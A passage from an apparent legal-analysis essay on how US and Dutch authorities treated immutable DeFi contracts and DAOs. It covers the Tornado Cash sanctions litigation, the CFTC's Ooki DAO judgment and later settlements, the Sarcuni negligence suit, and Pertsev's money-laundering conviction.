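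The delisting made that unlikely. The Block's *US Appeals Court allows battle over Tornado Cash sanctions to come to an end* (2025) reports that both sides asked the Eleventh Circuit to end the case, though they disagreed about when it became moot. The government said the delisting made it moot. Coin Center said it would be moot only when the Texas judgment could no longer be appealed, which shows that it trusted a court order more than an OFAC decision. On 3 July 2025 the Eleventh Circuit vacated the Florida ruling and ordered the lower court to dismiss the case, according to CryptoSlate's *US Court vacates Tornado Cash sanctions ruling, orders Florida case dismissal*.

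Vacating a ruling cancels its legal effect, so the Treasury lost the Florida decision in its favour. Coin Center lost the chance of a second appellate opinion agreeing with the Fifth Circuit's. Its executive director, Peter Van Valkenburgh, said the government was not interested in defending its "dangerously overbroad interpretation of sanctions laws". The Eleventh Circuit took no position on whether the pools are property, and courts in New York or Washington can still disagree with the Fifth Circuit.

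Congress could change the law nationwide. Bracewell (2024) thought someone would probably try to extend OFAC's authority expressly to immutable contracts, as the Fifth Circuit had invited Congress to do. The Clarity Act, a broader bill on digital asset markets, failed a procedural vote in the Senate on 15 September 2026 (PYMNTS, *Senate Voted No on Taking Crypto Seriously. What About Wall Street?*, 2026).

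OFAC still lists blockchain addresses when it can connect them to somebody. On 9 September 2026 it sanctioned Xinbi Guarantee, which it classed as a criminal organisation operating in Burma, Thailand and Laos. *Transnational Criminal Organizations Designations; Counter Terrorism Designation* (2026) includes more than fifty Tron blockchain addresses. Listing them is compatible with *Van Loon* if people in the organisation hold the keys to the money at those addresses.

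### What no appeals court has decided

Pitman's 2023 decision answered several questions. The Fifth Circuit reversed it because of one answer and did not rule on the others, which it did not need to reach.

| Question | District court, 2023 | Fifth Circuit, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Are the immutable pools property? | Yes | No |
| Is Tornado Cash an entity that OFAC can designate? | Yes | Not decided |
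| Does it have an interest in the pools? | Yes | Not decided |
| Are its mutable contracts property? | Yes | Not decided, though the court suggested that some can be owned |
| Did the sanctions violate the First or Fifth Amendment? | No | The users did not appeal on this |

Whether Tornado Cash's founders, developers and DAO form an entity may matter most in practice. If they do, as Pitman held, OFAC could try to designate that entity again and leave the pools off the list. Americans could then use the pools but could not give the entity money, goods or services, including writing code for the DAO. If there is no entity, OFAC would have to list individuals, or show that some other foreign person has an interest in each contract it wants to block.

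Whether Tornado Cash has an interest in the pools no longer matters within the Fifth Circuit, because the pools are not property there. The question would still matter for the mutable contracts, and for the pools in a court that rejected the argument that they cannot be owned. In a new designation, OFAC could also answer Willett's objections to its evidence about fees by tracing the payments first and adding the results to the administrative record.

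Willett's remarks about mutable contracts do not bind later courts, because the users had challenged only the designation of the immutable pools. A designation of the relayer registry, which the DAO can change, would test those remarks. Suppose two Americans each withdraw 100 ether from the same immutable pool. One pays the network fee herself with ether she already has at a fresh address, and deals only with the pool. The other uses a relayer, which pays the registry's fee out of what it deducts from her withdrawal. If the registry were blocked property, an American relayer could not lawfully pay that fee. It is less clear whether the second user would also break the law, because she never deals with the registry directly.

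The ruling protects people much less than it protects code. Semenov's continued listing shows that OFAC can still sanction a developer and block the wallets he uses. Reed Smith's *The Fifth Circuit Limits OFAC's Ability to Sanction Crypto Transactions* adds that prosecutors can still charge people with sanctions violations, including on a theory of conspiracy. Such a charge concerns what someone did or agreed to do, and the government does not have to show that a pool is property.

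The front end is also more exposed than the pools. The Fifth Circuit did not analyse the website, tornado.cash, separately. Someone registers a web address and can redirect it or let it lapse, and someone pays for the servers that host the pages. The court found that no one had these kinds of control over the pools. OFAC delisted the website along with everything else, so no court has had to decide whether it could have stayed on the list by itself.

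### How use fell while the code kept running

Most users left the pools long before any court ruled on them. Cristodaro and colleagues collected the deposits and withdrawals in Tornado Cash's official pools on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Polygon, from each launch until 19 June 2025. Their data include about 469,000 deposits but leave out copies of the software that other people published. For each week, they measured the number of transactions in each pool and on each blockchain, the money held in the pools and its net flow, and the number of addresses using a pool for the first time.

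All four measures changed sharply in the week OFAC announced the sanctions. Within a month, the numbers of transactions and new users had each fallen by more than 90% on every chain. Activity in the 100-ether pool almost disappeared, while activity in the smaller Ethereum pools declined more gradually.

The pools accepted deposits as before, so the change came from how people responded. Cristodaro and colleagues suggest that wallet makers blocked the front end or displayed warnings, that companies that relay users' requests to the blockchain refused those for Tornado Cash, and that prominent developers distanced themselves from it. The researchers did not measure these effects separately. None of these people could pause a pool, but they could make it harder to reach and riskier to be seen using. A mixer needs many users to hide each one's transactions, so each departure also gave the remaining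 users another reason to leave. A lending protocol does not depend on having many users in the same way, so sanctions might reduce its use less.

The evidence that use failed to recover is weaker. The paper's abstract describes a limited recovery after the delisting, but its main text reports no rebound on any of the four measures. The data also end only 13 weeks after the delisting and about seven weeks after Pitman's judgment, when cautious users still had good reasons to wait, including Roman Storm's pending trial.

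Some of the paper's figures are also hard to reconcile. Each pool accepts only one fixed amount, so its balance can be calculated from the number of deposits and withdrawals. The 100-ether pool had 40,088 deposits and 38,794 withdrawals, which leaves 1,294 deposits, or 129,400 ether. With the three smaller Ethereum pools, the total in June 2025 was about 148,000 ether. But Cristodaro and colleagues also write that these pools had held more than 200,000 ether, lost over two-thirds of it within 18 months of the sanctions and kept shrinking. If they started near 200,000, they should have ended below 70,000. Either many withdrawals are missing from the counts or much of the ether came back. The drop in August 2022 is probably too large and sudden to be such an error, but the claim that nothing recovered needs better data.

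Comparing the periods before and after the sanctions also cannot isolate their effect. Dutch authorities announced the arrest of Alexey Pertsev, another Tornado Cash developer, on 12 August 2022, four days after the designation, so weekly data cannot separate fear of sanctions from fear of arrest. Cryptocurrency prices had also fallen steeply that year. A weak market would not by itself explain why activity collapsed on three blockchains in the same week, but it could have helped keep activity low afterwards.

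Cristodaro and colleagues acknowledge that they had no similar, unsanctioned mixer for comparison and could not see where users went. If thieves moved to other mixers or to private services that transfer money between blockchains, the fall in Tornado Cash's use overstates how much laundering the sanctions prevented. The transaction counts cannot settle this because they do not distinguish a hacker's deposit from Almeida's donation to Ukraine.

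## The CFTC's case against Ooki DAO and the orders that followed

The Treasury lost *Van Loon* because the sanctions statute covers only property. The CFTC does not face that obstacle because it enforces the Commodity Exchange Act, which regulates what people do and defines a person to include associations. In September 2022 the agency brought two actions over bZx, a leveraged trading protocol whose founders had handed their admin keys to a DAO. It settled with the founders and sued the DAO, by then called Ooki DAO.

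### A leveraged trade on bZx

Tom Bean and Kyle Kistner owned and controlled bZeroX, LLC, the company that ran bZx from June 2019. The settlement order, the CFTC's *In the Matter of bZeroX, LLC; Tom Bean; and Kyle Kistner*, describes how a trader could open a "5x long" position, a bet that ether would rise against DAI, a token pegged to the US dollar. Suppose that ether trades at 2,000 DAI, and ignore fees and interest:

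1. The trader sends 1 ether to a bZx contract as collateral.
2. The contract borrows 8,000 DAI from a pool that other users have funded.
3. It swaps the DAI for 4 ether on a separate exchange.
4. It locks the ether and creates a token that represents the position.
5. It sends the trader that token, which she can redeem later.

The position now contains 5 ether, worth 10,000 DAI, and a debt of 8,000 DAI. If ether rises by 10%, the 5 ether are worth 11,000 DAI and the trader's stake grows from 2,000 to 3,000, a gain of 50%. If it falls by 10%, she loses half her stake. A fall of 20% would wipe it out, so the protocol was set up to liquidate a position automatically once it had lost too much value. The users who funded the pool earned interest and received BZRX tokens, which let them vote on how to run the protocol.

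The Commodity Exchange Act treats a leveraged commodity trade with a retail customer as a futures trade unless the customer actually receives the commodity within 28 days, and it requires futures to trade on a registered exchange. A business that solicits or accepts orders for such trades and takes money or property as margin is a futures commission merchant, roughly a broker, and must register and check its customers' identities. The CFTC treats ether and DAI as commodities. Positions on bZx rolled over every 28 days and could stay open indefinitely.

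bZeroX had not registered as anything. Its website told traders that they could skip identity checks and presented this as an advantage. The company said it had collected about $50,000 in fees before June 2020 and about $500,000 between then and August 2021.

### What the founders did with the keys

Bean and Kistner alone held the admin keys. According to the CFTC, the keys let them change the code, pause trading, block deposits or withdrawals, and direct what happened to the money in the contracts. These keys gave far more power than the pause key in the earlier lending example. The founders paused trading and suspended withdrawals after several incidents in which outsiders allegedly exploited flaws in the code and stole users' assets.

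Around 23 August 2021, bZeroX transferred control of the protocol, including the keys, to the bZx DAO, which renamed itself Ooki DAO that December. Kistner told users on a public call that the change would make bZx "future-proof". He said that when regulators asked the founders to comply, there would be "nothing we can really do because we've given it all to the community".

At most, this was true of Bean and Kistner as individuals. They gave the keys to a group that could still do everything the company had done if enough token holders agreed, rather than sending them to an address that nobody controls. Any holder could propose a change on the DAO's forum. If it attracted support, the holders might hold a non-binding vote and then a binding one on the blockchain, and individuals the DAO had authorised carried out the result. The day after the handover, Bean and Kistner proposed a budget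 for marketing, development and legal costs, and the holders approved it. The DAO later voted to compensate members who had lost money in another theft. Meanwhile, the founders kept promoting the protocol.

### How a vote made someone a member

The founders' plan depended on regulators having nobody to pursue once the company was gone. The CFTC argued that the DAO was an unincorporated association, "a voluntary group of persons, without a charter, formed by mutual consent" for the common objective of governing the protocol. In its view, anyone who voted tokens to affect the outcome of a proposal had joined the group, whether or not they considered themselves a member. Because the DAO was organised for profit, it argued, members were personally liable for its debts, as partners are.

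The fees matter at this last step because the CFTC needed to show that the DAO was a for-profit association in order to apply partnership law. It cited the DAO's fees and revenue, along with payments to members, as evidence. The Act's rule on off-exchange trading does not itself require that a person earn anything to break it.

For the period before the handover, the agency used a much more conventional theory. It held Bean and Kistner liable as "controlling persons" because they had controlled bZeroX and had either knowingly induced its violations or failed to act in good faith. Because this theory depends on control of the company, a founder who runs a company cannot escape it by making the company's smart contracts immutable.

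Without admitting or denying the findings, the founders and bZeroX agreed to pay a total of $250,000, and the founders agreed to stop taking part in the DAO. Paul Hastings' *Voter Beware* points out that the order was a negotiated settlement, not a court decision, but that it left the CFTC free to pursue other voters later.

CFTC Commissioner Summer Mersinger dissented. In *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Summer K. Mersinger Regarding Enforcement Actions*, Mersinger (2022) supported the charges against bZeroX and against the founders as its controllers, and agreed that conduct illegal for a corporation is also illegal for an association. She objected to making people liable for having voted.

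Congress had given the CFTC three grounds for holding a person responsible for someone else's violation: the violator acted as that person's agent, the person aided and abetted the violator, or the person controlled the violator. Membership in an association is not one of these grounds, so to hold members liable the CFTC had relied on two contract disputes and a personal injury lawsuit, all between private parties and decided under state law. Mersinger doubted that such cases could support penalties that only a government can impose.

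She also gave an example of how arbitrary the rule could be. If two people hold the same DAO's tokens and only one votes on a proposal unrelated to derivatives law, the voter becomes liable for every violation the DAO commits and the other holder does not. Katten's *Holders of DAO Governance Tokens Beware* concluded that holders should not vote.

This closely resembles the problem with off-switches. If a DAO holds the keys, its members can pause an unlawful protocol or add identity checks only by voting. Under the CFTC's theory, members who vote for compliance take on the same liability as those who vote against it, while someone who ignores the matter appears to be safer. But the CFTC called voting "an unambiguous way" to join, which leaves open whether there are other ways. A large holder who wrote proposals but never voted on them could hardly rely on the order for protection.

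Mersinger's alternative was to charge Bean and Kistner with aiding and abetting. They knew how the protocol worked, set up the DAO to run it in the same way, and kept soliciting traders. Under this theory, the same two people would have been liable for what they did. Someone who had voted once on an unrelated proposal would seldom be liable, because the CFTC would have to prove that she knew about the wrongdoing and intended to assist it. Aiding and abetting seems the better rule, and the CFTC would have lost little by adopting it here.

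### Serving a lawsuit through a chat box

The DAO had no address, no officers and no agent to accept legal papers, so the CFTC delivered its complaint through the help chat and the discussion forum on the DAO's website. Soon afterwards somebody posted on the forum about the lawsuit and what to do next, but the DAO never appeared in court.

Four groups appeared as amici, outsiders who file briefs to inform a court: LeXpunK, a community of lawyers and developers; the DeFi Education Fund, a decentralized finance advocacy group; and the investment firms Paradigm and Andreessen Horowitz. They argued that a DAO is a technology, so suing one is like suing the internet. They also argued that Ooki DAO did not meet the definition of an unincorporated association, and that a message in a chat box was not proper notice. According to the National Law Review's *CFTC Ooki DAO Enforcement Action Update*,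 they wanted the CFTC to identify and serve the individuals who had broken the rules. The CFTC replied that it could sue an association without serving every member.

At a hearing on 7 December 2022, the amici did not deny that people had used the platform for unlawful trading, according to The Block's *CFTC and crypto lawyers duke it out over service in Ooki DAO case* (2022). They argued that the government should have to follow the rules of service exactly because the case was so novel and the stakes so high. Judge William Orrick partly agreed. He accepted that the DAO knew about the case but ordered the CFTC to serve at least one token holder as well, according to Willkie's *CFTC Brings First-of-Its-Kind Lawsuit Against a Decentralized Autonomous Organization* (2023). Bean and Kistner were the obvious candidates.

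A week later, on 20 December, Orrick rejected the amici's main argument. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Concluding That Service Has Been Achieved* (2022), he held that the CFTC was suing "an entity, not a technology". His explanation was almost entirely about the keys. The CFTC could have sued bZeroX for using the keys to control the protocol, so once the keys passed to the token holders, it could sue their organisation for the same thing. He limited this reasoning to "this specific case", so it does not cover a DAO that has no power over the contracts associated with it.

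The amici disagreed about whom the CFTC should have sued instead. LeXpunK thought it had to sue individuals, while Paradigm argued that individuals could not be liable merely for voting. If both were right, the CFTC could sue the people who ran the website or marketed the protocol, but not people who had only voted. The amici also predicted that no defendant would appear and that the agency would win by default. Orrick was not persuaded, because the DAO clearly knew about the lawsuit and could decide whether to defend it.

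### A judgment against an absent defendant

As predicted, Orrick ruled for the CFTC on 8 June 2023 in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Default Judgment* (2023). The agency had alleged three violations, and he gave a different basis for each.

The first charge was trading outside a registered exchange. Orrick held that the DAO had executed the trades or confirmed their execution "by controlling the Protocol and providing the platform and liquidity pool". He relied heavily on the DAO's control of the protocol's keys, noting that token holders could vote to update the code, pause trading and direct funds.

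The second violation was acting as an unregistered futures commission merchant. Orrick relied on evidence of soliciting, namely the public website, social media advertising and the founders' statements. He did not mention the keys or discuss whether the DAO had accepted customers' margin, although the CFTC had quoted the margin part of the definition in its order against the founders. The third violation, failing to check customers' identities, followed from the second because the duty to check applies to futures commission merchants.

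The statute allowed a penalty of $214,514 for each violation, so the total was $643,542. Orrick also permanently barred the DAO from further violations, partly because the founders had apparently moved the business into a DAO to avoid regulation.

The CFTC also wanted the website removed. The amici opposed this, but Orrick agreed with the agency that closing the site was "critical to shutting down the Protocol" and might be the only way to give the injunction any effect. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Judgment* (2023) required the DAO to take down the pages through which it offered leveraged trading. It also covered American web hosts and domain registrars, which were much easier to find than the token holders, and required any that learned of the order to remove the pages within their control.

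Judge Orrick did not expressly order anyone to use the keys to stop the protocol, which is strange in a case that depended so much on the power to stop it. His ban on executing these trades arguably required the DAO to pause the protocol, since it could. Even with the website gone, traders could still have used the contracts directly until somebody with a key intervened.

The decision's weight in other cases depends on which part a later court relies on. On a motion for default judgment, a judge assumes that the plaintiff's properly pleaded facts are true. Orrick said so repeatedly and declined to adopt the CFTC's proposed "findings of fact." Nobody produced evidence about who controlled the keys or how many people voted. The amici argued that token holders' votes had nothing to do with opening orders or positions, but Orrick replied that he had already found the holders controlled the keys.

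Judge Orrick also wrote that the founders, Bean and Kistner, had "admitted" to running an unlawful platform. In their settlement they neither admitted nor denied it, but they agreed that the CFTC could treat the findings as true in its other proceedings. That agreement makes Orrick's description less wrong than it looks, but Bean and Kistner could not make admissions for thousands of strangers who held the same token.

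The ruling that a DAO can be an unincorporated association deserves more weight, because four well-funded groups argued against it and lost. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Court Rules Digital Asset DAOs Can Be Sued by the CFTC* (2023) notes that Judge Orrick considered the issues to be of first impression, meaning no court had decided them before. He is a trial judge, however, so other courts do not have to follow his ruling. He entered judgment against the organisation alone, so the theory that individual voters are personally liable rests on the founders' settlement.

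### If the founders had destroyed the keys

Suppose that in August 2021 Bean and Kistner had sent every admin power to the zero address instead of to the DAO. The DAO would still exist, run the website, vote on marketing and receive the fees that the code pays into its treasury, but it could not change or pause the code.

The founders would still have been liable for the two years before, when they ran the company, solicited the traders and took the fees.

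The case against the DAO would have been harder, but probably not hopeless. Orrick's reason for calling it an entity would no longer work as he wrote it, because there would be no keys for the token holders to use. The CFTC could have argued instead that people who vote on how to spend a shared treasury are still a group with a common purpose.

On the off-exchange trading claim, Orrick's finding that the DAO executed trades by controlling the protocol would have failed. But the statute lists other conduct that is enough on its own for liability, including running a business in the United States to solicit or accept orders for such trades. A website that invited Americans to open leveraged positions fits that description well. The CFTC would have needed a different argument, but it would probably still have won on this claim.

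The broker charge looks more vulnerable. The definition requires accepting traders' collateral as well as soliciting, and the CFTC would have to show both. A DAO that did not publish the original contracts and cannot move the assets in them could reasonably argue that it accepted no collateral. If that argument had succeeded, the charge about identity checks would also have failed, and the penalty would have been $214,514 by the same calculation.

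A judge might also have considered motive. Orrick treated the handover as a sign that violations would continue, because it seemed intended to avoid the law. The inference would have been much the same if Kistner had announced that he was burning the keys so that regulators would find there was nothing he could do.

The keys made the CFTC's case easier, and destroying them might have removed some of the charges. Closing the website, leaving the treasury alone and stopping the advertising would have reduced the DAO's future exposure much more. But those steps would have meant giving up the business, which is presumably why Bean and Kistner preferred a plan that let them keep it.

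### Sarcuni and the stolen key

The keys created a different kind of liability in a lawsuit by nineteen bZx users. *Christian Sarcuni, et al. v. bZx DAO, et al* (2023), from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of California, describes their allegations. In November 2021, about ten weeks after the handover, a hacker emailed a bZx developer a Word document containing malicious software. When the developer opened it, the hacker obtained a private key that gave access to all the protocol's assets on two of the three blockchains it used. The hacker took about $55 million, including $1.7 million from the nineteen users, whose individual losses ranged from $800 to $450,000.

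If this is accurate, the DAO's control was less collective than the CFTC described. Token holders debated and voted on proposals, but one developer's computer could be used to move most of the money. The thief got nothing on Ethereum, the third blockchain, because the team had finished adding security measures there.

The users sued for negligence, naming the founders, two of their companies and two outside firms as partners in the DAO. On 27 March 2023 the court let much of the case proceed. California law does not usually let people recover purely financial losses caused by negligence unless the two sides have a special relationship. The court found such a relationship because the protocol existed to serve users like these, and because another theft was foreseeable after three hacks in 2020, with initial losses of about $9 million. The defendants had argued that bZx was "non-custodial",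 meaning that users kept control of their own assets. The court called this distinction meaningless when a hacker with one developer's key could take everything.

The court dismissed the claims against Bean and the two companies but allowed the users to try again. It kept the claims against Kistner and the outside firms, holding that the users had plausibly alleged that the DAO was a general partnership. Proskauer's *DAO Deemed General Partnership in Negligence Suit over Crypto Hack* describes this as apparently the first time a court had examined a DAO's status under state law in any depth. Because the ruling was on a motion to dismiss, the court again assumed that the alleged facts were true. But defendants were present to contest the law, which makes the case a better test than *Ooki*.

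*Sarcuni* may also extend liability further than the CFTC did. JD Supra's *DAO or Dare* explains that token holders could be liable as members for everything the DAO did, whereas the CFTC had counted only those who voted. If so, Katten's advice not to vote would not protect anyone from a private lawsuit. Courts do not all agree. Winston & Strawn's *DAOs Watch Out* (2024), about a later case against Lido DAO, says the view that all token holders can be partners is "not unanimously held". It quotes a passage about an investor whom nobody had accused of taking part in Lido's governance.

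*Sarcuni* is in some ways more worrying than the CFTC's case for developers deciding whether to keep an off-switch. The court recognised a duty to take reasonable care in managing the protocol, and a team with no powers has much less to manage. This particular theft could not have happened if the developer's key had not existed. But the users' complaint was that a single phishing email was enough to steal the key, not that the key existed. A multisig would have addressed much of that complaint, and the team's own precautions on Ethereum worked. The case is at least as much a reason to guard a key properly as to destroy it.

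### Three orders in one day

Mersinger later wrote that the *Ooki* case established that a centralized exchange cannot escape liability by becoming decentralized. The case did not resolve what happens to a firm whose protocol ran on smart contracts from the start. On 7 September 2023 the CFTC settled with three such firms, Opyn, Deridex and ZeroEx.

Deridex had the most control over its protocol. The CFTC's *In the Matter of Deridex, Inc* concerns a protocol on the Algorand blockchain that let traders open positions worth up to fifteen times their collateral. The agency found that Deridex retained "substantial control" because it could update the code to suspend trading or block deposits. The firm handled only about $1.65 million in trades, on which it earned less than $100.

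When investigators contacted Deridex, it immediately switched the protocol into a wind-down mode that allowed no new deposits or positions. The CFTC reduced the penalty because of this, although Deridex's power to stop the protocol was also evidence against it. A firm with immutable contracts could not have made the same change.

Opyn sold a token that tracked the square of ether's price, an index that quadrupled when ether's price doubled. The CFTC's order *In the Matter of Opyn, Inc* found that Opyn had "a degree of control" because it could charge a fee for creating tokens and could shut the protocol down, which would unwind every trade. The order cited these powers even though Opyn had never used them. Opyn had also blocked US internet addresses to keep Americans out, but the CFTC considered this insufficient. The firm added further blocks after the inquiry began.

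Yet the agency did not mention these powers in either order when it explained why the firm had broken the law. It relied on the websites and the publication of the contracts. The CFTC reasoned that each firm had accepted customers' collateral by creating and deploying contracts designed to take it. That reasoning would also apply to a contract its makers could no longer control. It would have been harder to apply to Ooki DAO if the DAO had not held the keys, because the DAO had inherited its protocol from bZeroX.

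ZeroEx had built the 0x protocol for trading digital assets and ran a front end for it called Matcha. The thousands of pairs that people could trade there included a few leveraged tokens issued by an unrelated company. The issuer's contracts borrowed and traded automatically, so a buyer earned about 20% on a 10% rise in ether without having to borrow anything herself. ZeroEx charged no fees on these trades.

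The CFTC's order *In the Matter of ZeroEx, Inc* contains no finding that the firm could change or pause its contracts. The agency relied on its 2020 guidance, under which someone who facilitates a leveraged trade can count as offering it. ZeroEx met this standard "by deploying a decentralized protocol" and operating a front end, Matcha. It responded to the inquiry by removing the tokens from Matcha, which required no control over the protocol. Goodwin (2023) contrasted the result with a federal court's dismissal of a private suit against Uniswap over scam tokens.

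### Uniswap Labs and the contracts nobody could upgrade

A year later, the CFTC applied the same standard to Uniswap Labs, which had helped develop the Uniswap protocol, published versions of it on Ethereum and ran its best-known front end. People could also reach the protocol through websites unconnected to the firm. The CFTC's order, *In the Matter of Universal Navigation Inc. d/b/a Uniswap Labs* (2024), describes the protocol as unchangeable, quoting the phrase "persistent, non-upgradable smart contracts".

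Users of Uniswap Labs' front end had traded some of the same leveraged tokens that appeared on Matcha. The trades totaled about $21.5 million over two and a half years, less than 0.25% of the front end's volume. Uniswap Labs collected no trading fees on them, but it paid $175,000 under the CFTC's order.

The immutability of the contracts played no part in the CFTC's legal reasoning. If it helped Uniswap Labs at all, it may have done so through a small change of wording. In a footnote to the ZeroEx order, the CFTC treated ZeroEx as an offeror because it deployed the protocol and ran the front end. In the corresponding footnote about Uniswap Labs, the CFTC cited only the front end. If the change was deliberate, a firm could limit its exposure by filtering or closing its website, even if the protocol kept running. But relying on the footnote would be risky, because elsewhere in the Uniswap Labs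 order the CFTC wrote that the firm had broken the law through its use of the interface "and the Protocol".

| Firm | Power over the contracts, as the CFTC described it | Value of the trades | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deridex (2023) | Change code, suspend trading, block deposits | $1.65 million | $100,000 |
| Opyn (2023) | Shut down the protocol, impose a fee | $540 million | $250,000 |
| ZeroEx (2023) | None mentioned | $117 million | $200,000 |
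| Uniswap Labs (2024) | None mentioned; contracts "non-upgradable" | $21.5 million | $175,000 |

The penalties are a poor guide to how much weight the CFTC gave to control. Deridex paid about 6% of the value of the trades, while Opyn paid less than 0.05%. All four companies faced the charge about off-exchange trading, but only Deridex and Opyn, not ZeroEx or Uniswap Labs, were also charged with running an unregistered trading facility, acting as an unregistered broker and failing to check customers' identities.

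Four settlements are too few to show whether having an off-switch led to the extra charges. The two firms with off-switches had also designed the derivatives themselves and built protocols for trading them, while the other two ran general exchanges where a few leveraged tokens created by others were traded. That difference alone could explain the extra charges.

### Objections to the later orders

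Mersinger dissented again in both years. Mersinger (2023), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Summer K. Mersinger Regarding Enforcement Actions*, asked whether someone who develops a protocol for lawful purposes is "forever liable" if others use it unlawfully. This is the right question about ZeroEx. If deploying a protocol is part of the offence and nobody can withdraw the protocol, its makers have no obvious way to stop offending, whereas developers who can shut a protocol down at least have that option.

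She also doubted that such firms could comply by registering, because the agency had written its rules for centralized businesses. Skadden's *CFTC Charges DeFi Developers With Facilitating Off-Exchange Trading* (2023) similarly observes that the CFTC seemed to require centralized control that decentralized protocols inherently lack. For example, a firm can ask for a passport on its own website, but an immutable contract without an identity check will trade with anyone who skips the website. To check identities on every trade, the developers would have to build the check into the contract before publishing it, or keep the power to add one.

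Mersinger (2024), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Summer K. Mersinger Regarding Settlement with Uniswap Labs*, complained that the CFTC was punishing an attempt to obey the law. Uniswap Labs had blocked the tokens from its front end after the 2023 orders, and the CFTC then charged it for the period before the block. Mersinger feared that any DeFi platform could now be liable for anything people did on its protocol, and compared this to prosecuting Henry Ford because bank robbers drove Fords.

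The order is narrower than the fear suggests, if the footnote means what it appears to mean. Unlike Ford, who had no part in a robbery once he had sold the car, Uniswap Labs was still running the website through which people bought the tokens and could remove them from it, as it eventually did. The comparison fits a developer who publishes a contract and has no further involvement, and the CFTC has not yet charged anyone for that alone.

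A second commissioner dissented for a different reason. Pham (2024), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Caroline D. Pham on DeFi Enforcement Action*, argued that the agency had no evidence about the tokens' terms beyond the word "leveraged" in their names, and so had not shown that it had jurisdiction over them. This criticism seems overstated, since the order describes how the issuer's contracts borrowed and traded to produce the leverage. She also objected that the CFTC was making policy for a whole industry through settlements, without first asking for public comment. That objection is harder to answer, because every firm settled, probably for less than a trial would have cost, and so no judge has decided whether operating a front end to an immutable contract violates the Act.

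The CFTC (2024) called its order against Uniswap Labs part of a "continuing enforcement focus" on decentralized finance. Four months later, in January 2025, Pham became the agency's acting chairman. A new chairman can decide not to bring such cases, but the provisions the CFTC used against Ooki DAO and the four firms are statutory, so a later commission could use them again unless Congress or a court prevents it.

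## The criminal cases against Tornado Cash's developers

Founders in the CFTC's cases risked a fine at most, but all three founders of Tornado Cash have faced criminal charges, for which prosecutors can seek prison. The Dutch authorities charged Alexey Pertsev, and federal prosecutors in New York charged Roman Storm and Roman Semenov. Only Storm has stood trial in New York. Both cases drew heavily on the Lazarus Group's theft of more than $600 million in 2022. The founders had given up their power over the pools almost two years earlier, so nobody could have made a pool reject the stolen ether.

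### Pertsev's conviction in the Netherlands

Dutch police arrested Pertsev on 10 August 2022. On 14 May 2024 the Court of East Brabant in 's-Hertogenbosch convicted him of habitual money laundering and sentenced him to 64 months in prison. The court found that he and the other founders had laundered 535,809 ether, worth about $1.2 billion, from 36 thefts (Court of East Brabant, 2024). About a third of it came from the Lazarus Group's theft. The prosecutors had counted only publicly reported thefts of more than $5 million. Without those limits, the court put the total at $2.2 billion, almost 30% of all the ether deposited. Pertsev also lost a Porsche and cryptocurrency worth about €1.9 million, according to the Dutch judiciary's summary, *Developer of Tornado Cash gets jail sentence for laundering billions of dollars* (Rechtspraak, 2024).

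Pertsev's lawyers argued that Tornado Cash never held anyone's ether. The court accepted this but found that it made no difference, because the prosecutors had charged him only with concealment. The Dutch offence also covers acts such as acquiring, possessing, transferring and converting criminal property, which a person can hardly do without some control over it. But a person can conceal or disguise where property came from, where it went or who owns it while someone else holds it. The pools did this by cutting the visible link between deposits and withdrawals.

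The lawyers also argued that Pertsev no longer had any influence over the contracts. The court thought they were presenting him as a helpless bystander, when he and the other founders had conceived, made and run the whole service. In the court's view, the contracts' "autonomous, unchangeable, and unstoppable nature" could not excuse the founders because they had chosen it, and Pertsev should have built in a way to act against abuse if he wanted one.

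Taken alone, this reasoning would cover too many people. A company that makes safes without a back door, or a messaging app whose messages it cannot read, has also chosen to be unable to help the police. The court distinguished Pertsev by his intent. Under Dutch law, it was enough that he knowingly accepted a significant chance that thieves would use Tornado Cash, even if he did not want them to. Dutch lawyers call this conditional intent. He had taken part in chats about thefts whose proceeds were going into the pools. His phone contained requests for help from police and private parties, and the founders had drafted a standard reply explaining that they could do nothing. He kept improving the service until his arrest.

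Handing governance to the DAO in December 2020 did not help him either. The founders and a couple of investors received 30% of the TORN tokens, few other people voted, and the team sometimes made changes without asking the community. The court gave a second reason that would apply even to a genuine handover: because the DAO could not alter the pools, transferring governance to it could not shift responsibility for them. On this view, the people who make an immutable contract remain responsible for it.

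### Immutability as evidence against him

The court also counted immutability as evidence of intent. It found that almost every step in Tornado Cash's development had made it more useful to people with something to hide. Its examples were the 100-ether pool, the front end that required no identification, the relayer software, and the surrender of the operator role in May 2020. In explaining the sentence, the court called Tornado Cash a backdoor for financing crime and said the founders had designed it so that nobody could change or stop it.

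The operator role is a doubtful example. The court wrote that giving it up assured users of complete anonymity without the risk of human interference, but the zero-knowledge proof already hid which deposit a withdrawal came from, even from the operator. Giving up the role protected depositors against theft by the founders, a protection that honest users wanted as much as criminals did.

An early version of the code had a switch for refusing deposits. By deleting it, the founders lost a way to obstruct thieves. The Lazarus Group sent ether worth almost $450 million through Tornado Cash between 5 April and 19 May 2022. With the switch, the founders could have closed the 100-ether pool in the first week. The laundering took more than six weeks, so even a DAO vote might have been quick enough to interrupt it. However, closing the pool would have shut out everyone else as well.

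The founders did use some of the control they still had. In April 2022 they announced that the front end would block addresses on a sanctions list. The court gave Pertsev no credit for this, because a thief could first move the ether through another address, or use a copy of the front end without the filter. Pertsev admitted he had known in advance that the filter would not stop hackers. The court also gave no weight to a tool from June 2020 that let users prove where their money had come from, because only people with legitimate money would choose to use it.

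Once the pools were immutable, the founders could filter users mainly through the front end, and users could easily avoid any filter there. The CFTC was easier to satisfy, since it charged Uniswap Labs only for the period before the firm filtered its front end. But the Dutch judges said that, even without a key, Pertsev could have stopped promoting Tornado Cash, warned the public about its misuse or reported the stolen deposits to the authorities.

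Pertsev's lawyers also argued that prosecutors should have ordered him to make criminal data inaccessible before charging him. Dutch law at the time protected communication providers from prosecution if they obeyed such an order. The court answered that Pertsev was not a communication provider, and that it was unclear what data he would have had to make inaccessible. This protection depends on being able to comply with an order, so it offers little to developers who can no longer shut anything down.

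Pertsev said lawyers had advised the founders that no compliance rules applied to Tornado Cash, but the Dutch court called this irrelevant. Even a person with no duty to check customers' identities is still forbidden to launder money. Bitcoin Magazine's *Developing Financial Privacy Tools Was Today Criminalized By The Dutch Court* therefore slightly misstates the decision when it concludes that the judges struck down the common assumption that developers who never take custody of funds are exempt from anti-money-laundering measures.

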